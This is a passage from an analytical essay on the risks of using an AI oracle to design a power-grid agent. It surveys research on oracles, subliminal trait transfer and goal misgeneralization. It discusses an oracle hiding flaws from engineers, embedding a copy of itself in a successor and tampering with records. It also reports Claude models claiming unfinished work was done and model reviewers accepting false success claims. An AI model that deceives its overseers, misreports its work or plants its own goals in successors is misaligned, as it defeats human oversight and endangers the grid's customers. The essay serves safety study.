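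A grid company could accept that drawback, but it would have more trouble using the method to get an agent design. The automatic system has to score a design that nobody has read, and the obvious way is to build the agent and see what it does. If the system does this on the real grid, it releases an unreviewed superhuman design. If it uses a simulated grid, the score is a proxy and may have loopholes like the one in the blackout log. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the oracle can't manipulate the scoring system, which is reasonable when the answer is a single number. But a design is software that the scoring system has to run, and the software could attack the system and give itself full marks. The oracle would have a strong incentive to design software that does this, even though it would have no reason to deceive the engineers.

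The same paper proposes a "low-bandwidth oracle", which can only choose from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. The company's engineers could write 32 designs and ask the oracle to choose the best, so its answer would contain only five bits of information. To score a choice between research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and a random one, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The company could likewise test the oracle's chosen agent and a random one in two similar districts. This might work well, but the agent would be no better than the best of the 32 designs its engineers wrote.

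### An AI that explains instead of acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose an oracle called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which produces theories that explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to calculate how likely an answer is to be true. They would train it to explain what people say and do, whereas today's language models learn to imitate and please people.

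Three features are meant to stop the system from developing preferences about the world. Its training objective is fixed and doesn't depend on what happens after it answers, so it can't improve its score by changing the world. That objective also has only one best solution, the correct probabilities, which leaves less room for a hidden aim to influence the answers. Finally, users can ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect, much as the counterfactual oracle predicts a world where nobody read its answer. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the one best solution. If so, it should become safer as it becomes more powerful, whereas they cite evidence that current AI systems become more prone to deception as their power grows. This is a research plan, and the argument about the best solution applies fully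 only to a system that reaches it.

Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help people build superintelligent AI more safely, among other uses, so requests like the grid company's are within its intended purpose. But "Design an agent to run our grid" is an instruction, not a statement that can be true or false, and many different designs might be acceptable. The company could use an ordinary search program to propose designs and ask Scientist AI how likely each one is to do what the company intends. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar approach for science, turning predictions into experiments without using a goal-seeking agent.

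Even if Scientist AI judges designs honestly, many of those it approves could be bad if good designs are rare. Suppose it approves every good design and wrongly approves only 1 bad design in 10,000. If 1 in 1,000 proposed designs is good, about 9% of the approved designs will be bad. If only 1 in a million is good, about 99% will be bad. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for grid agents. The company could also use Scientist AI as what Bengio and colleagues call a guardrail, which estimates the harm each of the agent's proposed actions might cause and blocks the dangerous ones. This gives the company a second chance to catch a bad design, if the guardrail can keep up with decisions made every second.

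### What an agent could do for the oracle

If the company's oracle has preferences and no such protection, an agent is useful to it only if it cares about what happens after its current answer. An oracle that cares only about its score for this design gains nothing from what the agent does after the design is scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this short-sightedness crucial for their low-bandwidth oracle, because an oracle that cared about later rewards could spread a dangerous plan over several harmless answers. But if the oracle wants almost anything lasting, an agent would help it a great deal, because the agent would control a power grid while the oracle is confined to a box.

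The oracle would also have to hide its intentions. This may not be hard if the engineers can't understand the design, although the oracle has to guess what checks they will run. Rejecting designs with visible flaws may not help much. *Outer Alignment is the Necessary Compliment to AI 2027′s Best Case Scenario*, a forum essay on a scenario about the future of AI, illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose that half of a model's possible flaws are easy to see, and a developer rejects 99 models before finding one with no visible flaws. If hidden flaws are just as common, the chance that this model has none of them is only about 1%.

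The calculation assumes that hidden and visible flaws are independent. If they have a common cause, a developer who fixes that cause removes both. But an oracle that is trying to deceive the company would put flaws where nobody is likely to look, and then even 1% would be too optimistic.

### An oracle that only wants its work to look good

An oracle could produce a bad design without scheming. If people train it by rewarding answers they approve of, it may learn to make its work look successful, which is easier than actually succeeding. AI systems already do this to some extent. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, describes one researcher's experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects that the models carried out largely on their own.

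The models often skipped the hardest parts of a project and then reported that they had finished, with a long list of what they had done. For example, when the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often left out substantial parts of the work without saying so. When the researcher asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually answered at once that it hadn't.

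The researcher also had other copies of the models review the work. This helped with simple cases, but the reviewers sometimes accepted false claims of success, occasionally even after the researcher had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated tended to look better despite achieving less, so a good review was a surprisingly poor sign of real progress.

The researcher doubts that the models have coherent secret goals or intend to sabotage anything. More likely, they picked up habits that earned good grades in training on tasks where the graders couldn't easily check the work. The evidence is mostly one person's experience, with harder tasks and less supervision than usual, and some people told the researcher that OpenAI's Codex had less of a problem. The researcher gives a 70% chance that the behaviour will be much rarer on similar tasks within a year, but thinks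 it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. Designing an agent that no engineer can understand is that kind of task.

Suppose the oracle could give the company either of two designs. One has an awkward control screen and causes a short blackout during the demonstration. The other performs flawlessly in the demonstration and writes excellent reports, but fails badly in an ice storm, a condition nobody thinks to test. An oracle that has learned to win approval will provide the second. The resulting agent would serve neither the company nor the oracle, which doesn't have to want the failure or even know about it.

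A desire to look successful might also grow into preferences about the world, which would be worse. The Redwood essay suggests that AI systems could learn to care about how their work appears over longer and longer periods. An oracle that wanted its design to look successful ten years later would have a reason to tamper with the records or with the people who judge it. A grid agent could help it satisfy such preferences.

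### Whether the oracle could align an agent with itself

An oracle with the wrong goals has them because its makers failed to give it the right ones. The oracle faces a similar problem in designing an agent that shares its goals, and it is unclear why it would succeed where its makers failed.

The oracle might not have aims it can build into the design. If it is a neural network, it may not be able to read its own goals from its weights or write them down. It can't train an agent and trust the result, because training could teach the agent the wrong goal too. It has to work in secret, and if the company resets it after every answer, it can't build a series of test agents and learn from its mistakes. Some goals also aren't useful to copy into an agent. For example, if the oracle wants a high score for its own answers, an agent that wants a high score for itself won't help.

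On the other hand, the oracle is far more capable than its makers and may understand alignment better. It may also be able to use a method suggested in the forum essay on AI 2027, in which an AI puts a copy of itself inside its successor. The successor would come up with plans, and the copy, an older and smaller model, would run many times to judge which plans best served its own goals. The oracle wouldn't have to describe its goals, just as a person can choose a painting without a theory of taste. The company can't use this method because it can't copy its engineers into a program.

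A weakness of the shortcut is that the copy's judgment is another proxy. An agent much more capable than the oracle could find plans that the copy liked only because it didn't understand them. But running a grid may not require an agent more capable than the oracle, so this might not matter much. The company could also check the design for the copy's weights, which would be conspicuous in what was supposed to be an ordinary program, though not in a trained model.

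I think the last of the four claims is therefore plausible but far from certain.

Doubt about whether the oracle can align an agent with itself shouldn't reassure the company much. If the oracle can, it could presumably align one with the company too, but isn't willing to. If it can't, it may produce an agent with goals that neither the oracle nor the company wanted.

### Trusting an agent whose actions nobody can predict

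An oracle that wanted a loyal agent would also have to decide whether to trust its own design, as would the company. Neither could work out everything the agent would do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied this problem in the 2010s. The basic observation is that a successor can't be smarter than its designer if the designer can predict everything it will do. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the "Vingean principle" in 2013, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that a designer has to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do.

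People have judged a machine's aims before without being able to predict its actions. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't know what moves it would make. But as the reference entry *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew how it searched through possible moves, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would be good at it. Chess is a simple case, though. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts a military drone, which engineers might be able to prove will obey certain rules, with an AI general that runs an entire war and can invent its own strategies.

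The most demanding kind of trust requires a mathematical proof, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a problem with such proofs that they called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the oracle and the agent reason with the same axioms and rules, T. The agent shuts down a power line only if it can prove in T that no hospital will lose power. The oracle tries to prove, also in T, that the agent is safe.

1. The oracle doesn't know which lines the agent will shut down. It does know that the agent will have a proof in T that each shutdown is safe.
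2. To conclude that the hospitals really are safe, the oracle needs to prove that whatever T proves about a shutdown is true. For a statement P, it needs □P → P, where □P means "T can prove P".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that T can prove □P → P only if it can already prove P itself.
4. The oracle would therefore have to prove in advance that each particular shutdown was safe, which is the work it wanted to leave to the agent.

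Adding a rule to T that everything T proves is true would not help. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1.

The oracle can avoid the obstacle by giving the agent a weaker system of rules, which T can prove to be reliable. If that agent designed another in the same way, the new agent would need an even weaker system, and so on. This is a serious problem for an AI that expects to improve itself thousands of times. It matters much less for a company that wants one grid agent, because that agent probably doesn't need the full strength of T to decide when to shut down a line.

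The obstacle may also be less serious for agents that reason with probabilities, as any real agent would have to. The MIRI agenda reports that many of these logical problems reappeared in early systems for reasoning about probabilities, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport argue in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason this way, a point they credit to Armstrong. They also sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the results of their actions, keep their properties over time. Even Fallenstein and Soares, who reviewed the earlier work on proof-based agents in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They studied proofs because these were the best available model for reasoning abstractly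 about a successor.

None of these results would stop a misaligned oracle from trying to design an agent that shares its goals. If the oracle has no influence while it stays in its box, a one-in-ten chance of success may be good enough. The company has three million customers to consider, so it needs much better odds that the agent will serve its purposes. The company also lacks the knowledge that Deep Blue's programmers had from writing the search themselves.

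## How a designing system's traits can pass to the agent unintended

An oracle could unintentionally pass some of its traits to the agent. Suppose it doesn't care what happens to the grid but has a habit of reporting success on unfinished work, as the Redwood researcher noticed in Claude. If the oracle helps to train the agent, the agent may pick up the habit. The habit would then be an inherited objective, which is a goal or trait of the designing system that reappears in the designed agent without anyone intending it.

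The oracle's traits can pass to the agent through the agent's training data, grading or starting weights. The oracle might write thousands of examples of good control-room decisions for the agent to copy. It might grade the agent's attempts, because a formula for cost and blackouts can't measure everything the company cares about. It might supply a smaller version of itself for the company to train further. The engineers would read the examples and remove any that looked wrong, but a trait can pass through data that shows no sign of it.

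### A preference in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which the journal *Nature* published in 2026. They took a "teacher" model with some trait and trained a "student" model on text from the teacher that had nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals. For wolves, the procedure was:

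1. The researchers told the teacher that it loved wolves and thought about them all the time.
2. The teacher continued lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, which left 10,000 lists.
4. The researchers trained the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction about wolves, to continue lists as the teacher had.
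5. They asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training on the numbers, and in 50.4% after training on them with the best settings and its usual system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation).

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the teacher's output in Cloud and colleagues' number experiments. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. But the effect is uneven, as Nief and colleagues could pass on a liking for eagles, owls and wolves but not for dolphins. It also takes a lot of data, with demonstrations usually relying on tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

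### Why imitation brings other traits with it

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can change how the model behaves. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling the teacher model to love cats has much the same effect as adding a single steering vector. This vector makes the teacher favour cats when asked about animals. It also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, in ways that mean nothing to a person. The student model learns to write similar numbers by acquiring roughly the same vector, so it also comes to favour cats.

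Blank and colleagues tested this by cancelling the vector inside the teacher while leaving the instruction in place, and nearly all of the transfer disappeared. When they cancelled the student's version of the vector, the student lost over half of the trait, so the vector explains most but not all of the effect.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem showing, in Vo and colleagues' summary, that if teacher and student start with the same weights, a small enough step of imitation on any data can't move the student away from the teacher. Distance is measured by the teacher's own loss, the error it was trained to reduce.

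A toy model with two weights shows roughly why. A question is a pair of numbers x, and the model answers w·x, which means that it multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds the results. Teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0), and then the teacher acquires a trait that moves its weights to (0.4, 0.2). The student now imitates the teacher on a question about numbers, x = (1, 1). The teacher answers 0.6 and the student answers 0. A training step of size η changes the student's weights by

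η × (teacher's answer − student's answer) × x.

If η is 0.25, the student moves to (0.15, 0.15). Suppose a question about animals is represented by (0.5, 1). The teacher's answer is 0.4, and the student's answer has risen from 0 to 0.225, although the student has never trained on a question about animals.

In general, if δ is the gap between the two sets of weights, the step is η(δ·x)x. The part of the step that points towards the teacher is proportional to (δ·x)², which is never negative, so a question may leave the student where it is but can't push it in the wrong direction. The step must be small because a large one can overshoot. With η at 2, the student would land at (1.2, 1.2), further from the teacher than it began. The starting weights matter because, in a real network, a given weight may have quite different functions in two models that started differently.

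The theorem guarantees very little about a finished agent. It covers only one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands, and it doesn't show how far the student moves or which traits it picks up. But it explains why the engineers can't make the data safe just by choosing a dull subject.

### Ten generations of owls

The company might later use its agent to train a replacement, so it matters whether a trait survives repeated copying. Vo and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same 7-billion-parameter model. They trained copies of it on 90 short exchanges in which every answer praised owls. Each of these teachers then wrote 30,000 continuations of number lists. The researchers kept only the continuations made up of digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy then wrote continuations to train the next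 one, and so on for ten generations. Only the teachers were trained on text about owls.

The researchers asked each model 20 new questions, such as which species a podcast should cover, three times each and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. All of the teachers' answers did, but across three lineages the share fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model mentioned no owls in 300 answers. More than half the decline came in the first step, when the training data changed from owl text to numbers.

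Vo and colleagues also looked for a trace of the trait inside the models. They measured how the owl training had shifted the teachers' activations, then how far each student's activations had moved in the same direction. To keep the test fair, they took the direction for each lineage from the other two lineages' teachers. The internal trace faded more slowly than the behaviour, and in the tenth generation it was still about 57% as strong as in the teachers.

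When the researchers removed the system prompt that every model had trained with, none of the tenth-generation students' 180 answers mentioned an owl, but the internal trace was present on every question. The teachers still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of their answers without the prompt. The researchers then took the shift that separated the original model from a tenth-generation student and applied it strongly to the original model. Even without the system prompt, the model now mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. The same procedure with two lineages that had not passed on the trait produced no mentions of owls.

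A company that watched only what its agent did could therefore miss a trait the agent still had. Comparing activations would be of limited help, because the researchers built their main probe from the teachers and knew to look for owls. The engineers could compare the agent with the model it started from, but they would have to guess what the difference meant.

These figures come from three lineages, two of which Vo and colleagues selected because a large share of their teachers' output passed the filter. Among eight teachers that all mentioned owls in every answer, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The teacher with the lowest share mostly wrote words instead of numbers, which left only 444 usable lists, and its lineage died out. When the researchers gave students of a successful teacher only 444 lists, the share of owl answers on another set of questions fell from 36.7% to 3.9%. Ten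 generations are also too few to show whether the trait would eventually vanish. And a strong, harmless preference for owls may not behave like a goal that would endanger a power grid.

### Passing on misalignment

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied a more worrying trait, misalignment. They made teachers misaligned by training them on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. Each student started from the same well-behaved model as its teacher and learned from the teacher on harmless questions. When the teacher wrote the answers, another AI model removed any that looked misaligned.

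They compared three ways of learning. In the simplest, the student copied the teacher's answers. In another, it also learned the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next word. In the last, the student wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability that it would have given to each word the student chose. The researchers then counted answers that were coherent but clearly unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were:

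| How the student learned | Trained on varied questions | Trained on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matched all of the teacher's probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Wrote its own answers, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the misaligned teachers did so 83.3% of the time. Training on maths problems passed on much less misalignment than training on varied questions, even with more than six times as many examples, but it still passed on some. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the correct answers supplied with the maths problems gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time.

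The scoring result is awkward for the grid company because its engineers would have nothing written by the oracle to inspect. They could inspect the agent's own answers, but when Askin and colleagues removed the misaligned answers before the student learned from the rest, just as much misalignment passed to the student.

The model that supplied the probabilities also mattered more than the model that wrote the text. With Qwen3-14B, students of a model that gave harmful medical tutoring misbehaved in about 53% of answers to four kinds of question. They misbehaved in about 52% when a different misaligned model wrote the text but the medical tutor still supplied the probabilities. So the company would gain little by getting its examples elsewhere if the oracle still supplied the probabilities for each word.

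The same process can also spread good behaviour. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with aligned teachers, the students became almost as well behaved as the original model. An oracle with good traits might therefore improve the agent in ways the recipe doesn't specify, but the company doesn't know whether its oracle's traits are good or bad.

### When the oracle only gives grades

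A probability for every word carries a lot of information, while an oracle that graded grid plans might give each plan only one mark. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested an even simpler signal. A neutral student wrote five number lists for each prompt, and a judge, which was a copy of the same model told to love a particular animal, picked the best and worst lists. Training the student on these choices made it like the animal more, and training it on the reversed choices made it like the animal less. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. However, the researchers took each choice from the judge's internal probabilities, so a judge that gives its verdict in words might pass on less.

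Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a method closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. Students wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored each attempt. Across 48 combinations of model, animals and type of text, the judge's preference clearly reached the student in 17. The changes were small, typically altering the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several cases the students' actual choices didn't change. They also used judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these preferences appeared in the students' writing.

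### Training text about AI

An agent can also pick up expectations about how AI behaves from text that openly discusses it. This would matter if the company's recipe involved training a language model from scratch on material that the oracle had written or selected. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on almost the same text. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's training text and well in the other's.

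The researchers gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. On questions that matched the topics of the invented documents, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the model trained without text about AI, 51% for the one given extra stories of bad AI, and 9% for the one given extra stories of good AI. On other questions, the good stories still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad ones made no difference.

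All four models then had the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good stories chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on the bad stories also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in later training. An oracle that wrote pessimistically about AI might therefore do less damage than expected.

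These are answers to multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer might still act badly when it runs something. But the company could try the method cheaply, even on a model that somebody else had mostly trained, because adding the good stories only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit.

### How far subliminal learning reaches

Many of the subliminal experiments changed only a small part of the student. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the existing weights alone and learns a correction to them. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of weights, the new table is

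W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α controls the size of the correction. The number r is the rank, and a low rank allows only simple corrections. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of this method. In their wolf experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 20.8% of its answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. When they removed the prompt used in training, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

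Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights of three models, but they treat low-rank training as part of how the effect works. In their experiments, students could still acquire a steering vector without low-rank training, but more weakly and less consistently, so the trait may have been too faint to notice. They also point out that Cloud and colleagues got subliminal learning in much simpler networks without such special conditions. Cloud and colleagues' most consistent results with language models came from OpenAI's training service, whose method OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

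Neither side has tested a teacher far more capable than its student. Training all the weights seems to weaken the effect, so the company would be sensible to do that, but it shouldn't assume that this removes the effect.

The company could also start from a model unrelated to the oracle. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits passed only between models that had the same base or behaved alike. Blank and colleagues explain that different models represent the same idea differently, so one model's odd numbers have little effect on another. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges from another model family. However, Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a trait passed between different kinds of model through ordinary language. A different starting model might protect the company well if the oracle supplied numbers, such as simulated demand, and less well if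 it wrote incident reports.

### Which designs are exposed

A trained model that the oracle made from its own weights is the most likely to pick up the oracle's traits unintentionally. It already has those traits unless later training has removed them. Because it also shares a base model with the oracle, any training examples or grades the oracle adds can reinforce them.

The more a training recipe uses the oracle's outputs, the greater the risk that it passes the oracle's traits to the agent. The company could take a recipe from the oracle but start from an unrelated model, train on its own records, and score the agent by measured costs and power cuts instead of the oracle's grades. That would block most of the known ways traits pass to the agent, but the company would lose much of what the oracle had to offer, and the measured score would still have loopholes like the one in the blackout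 log.

A program that the oracle wrote with no learned parts can't pick up traits through training, but it could still share the oracle's blind spots. If the oracle never considered that an ice storm might cut off the telephones as well as the power, the program might send repair crews instructions that they couldn't receive. If a program did rely on a trained model, for example to forecast demand, that model could inherit traits from its training data.

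## Goal misgeneralization: agents that learn the wrong goal from correct training

Even if the scoring rule is right, the oracle is honest and the agent has picked up none of the oracle's traits, training can still produce goal misgeneralization. This means the agent keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal its trainers didn't intend.

Suppose the grid company has solved the problem with its log. It trains the agent on a simulated grid, and the scoring rule uses the simulator's figure for unserved energy, which is exact because the simulator tracks which homes have power. The agent can't see that figure while it works, but it receives reports from customers' electricity meters, and in the simulator every meter that loses power reports it at once. So on every simulated day, an agent that tries to prevent blackouts and an agent that tries to prevent reported blackouts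 act the same way and get the same score.

Then the agent takes over the real grid, and an ice storm brings down the radio mast that carries meter reports from the eastern district. Power is short, so the agent has to cut somebody off. It can choose between two plans with the same running cost:

| Plan | Energy customers go without | Energy the meters report |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off part of the west | 50 MWh | 50 MWh |
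| Cut off the whole of the east | 200 MWh | 0 MWh |

An agent that had learned "no blackouts" would cut off part of the west, while one that had learned "no reported blackouts" would cut off the east. Cutting off the east is $1.5 million worse under the company's formula, at $10,000 per megawatt-hour, but the formula no longer affects what the agent does.

### When two goals fit the same training

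Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the failure exactly, as a step towards a theorem about whether training can guarantee honest answers. Let U be the training objective and S the set of conditions under which the agent trains. An agent shows goal misgeneralization under new conditions if:

1. under every condition in S, it does as well as possible by U; and
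2. under the new conditions, it does as well as possible by some other objective Ũ but very badly by U.

Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if both objectives have exactly the same best policies under every condition in S. Ũ diverges substantially from U if there is some condition under which every policy that is best by Ũ is very bad by U. Friedl and colleagues prove a lemma about such pairs. If the training method may produce any agent that does as well as possible in training, it may produce one that pursues Ũ elsewhere. For the grid, the proof goes like this:

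1. Imagine an agent that always picks the best plan for preventing reported blackouts, whatever the weather.
2. On every simulated day, the best plans for preventing reported blackouts are also the best plans for preventing blackouts. The agent therefore gets the highest possible score in training.
3. The training method may produce any agent with the highest possible score, so it may produce this one.
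4. When the mast comes down, this agent cuts off the east.

The proof is short because most of the result follows from the assumption that the training method is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all its developers know, it may produce either. A real training method can therefore count as indifferent even though it favours some solutions over others. The company can conclude from the lemma that its agent may have the wrong goal despite a perfect training score, but it can't work out how likely that is.

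### Neither a bad request nor a lack of skill

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed one test through lack of skill and another because it had learned the wrong goal. In a simulated world, the agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from one attempt to the next. During training it shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, a failure of skill. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around every obstacle, and kept following even though it could see the penalties it was collecting.

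The researchers had rewarded only the correct order, so the reward didn't cause the failure. The agent's skill also made the result worse, because an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1 instead of a large negative total.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a badly stated goal and a wrongly learned one lead to different scores. An agent that exploits a bad reward function scores high on it, while an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores low on a reward function that may be good. The company could use this difference to diagnose a failure afterwards. Its old formula gave the relabelling plan a good score because the formula used the faulty log, whereas the new formula gives the plan to cut off the east a bad score.

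Shah and colleagues add a condition that excludes more failures of skill. The agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. They count an agent as having the wrong goal if its behaviour fits that goal and not the right one, even if the agent contains no representation of the goal and doesn't want anything.

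### Coins, keys and trees

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't just memorise them. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

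They then trained other agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. A little variation helped less in a maze game, where the researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

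In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A grid agent trained on years of fuel shortage might likewise hoard fuel when it was plentiful.

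The CoinRun agent also learned two different wrong goals. Its critic, the part that estimated how much reward was coming, gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. Its actor, the part that chose the moves, headed right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot the critic rated highest. Engineers who studied only the critic would have wrongly predicted what the agent would do.

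Shah and colleagues found the failure in quite different systems:

- They trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters in games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around and shields were useful. In games of 200 steps, it went on collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. An agent trained on games of 100 steps had no such trouble.
- An agent earned rewards for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. As it became better at chopping, it cut down every tree in most of its worlds and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing.
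- They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sums that each contained two unknown quantities it had to ask about. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?"

The tree-chopping agent is the most relevant example for the grid because it created the new situation itself by becoming more skilful, without anyone moving a coin or changing the rules. A superhuman grid agent could also put the grid into conditions that never occurred in its training.

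### Agents that search for plans

The CoinRun agent may have learned only a habit of moving right. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a more powerful kind of learned system. Training is a search for weights that score well, and it could produce a network that also searches, looking through possible plans for the one that does best by some objective. The paper calls the training process the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser. Inner alignment is the problem of making the network's objective match the intended one.

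Good results don't prove that a network searches for plans. A grid agent could prevent blackouts with a large collection of habits, such as starting a gas plant whenever the wind drops on a cold evening. If such an agent had the wrong goal, it could do harm only where its habits happened to lead to harm. An agent that searched could find new harmful plans. If its goal were to have no reported blackouts, and a new job gave it access to the meters' software, it might discover that switching off the meters achieved that goal.

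Langosco and colleagues treat learning a wrong goal and learning to search as separate matters, because a network can do either without the other. Their experiments don't show that any agent had learned to search.

Learned search creates an ambiguity that extra levels may not remove. An agent that understood its situation might have the goal "serve the company" or "serve the company until training ends, then do something else". Both goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, however varied, as long as the agent can tell when training is over.

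### Training on the levels that go worst

Varying the levels fixed CoinRun because the researchers knew what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a way to find the right levels automatically. In the paper, a level is "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal.

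Ordinary training optimizes the average score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the levels is distinguishing, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average. Training usually stops short of the best possible average by some small amount ε, so the wrong goal can survive if α is no more than ε. For example, if masts come down on one simulated day in a thousand, an agent that always cuts off the silent district loses at most 0.001 on average, and training may well stop before correcting a loss that small.

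The alternative is to train on the levels with the most regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the best score possible there minus the score that π gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the average score and the maximum is over all policies π′. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, its regret is high wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the agent learns to find the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the agent's worst regret to within ε of the minimum, its average score on any mixture of the levels is within ε of the best possible.

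They tested this in three maze games. In one the cheese was usually in a corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of the game with keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% of the levels available. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and key games until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. The dish game needed only about 1%. Because these thresholds vary so much, we can't use the 2% that worked for CoinRun to predict how much variety a grid agent would need.

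All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner game when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some succeeded with fewer. The strongest version performed well in all three games even at 1 in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze exactly. Without that program, the method has to estimate the best score from the agent's past attempts. This estimation worked badly in the key game, where the agent had rarely done well in levels with few chests. One regret-based method did worse in that game than ordinary training.

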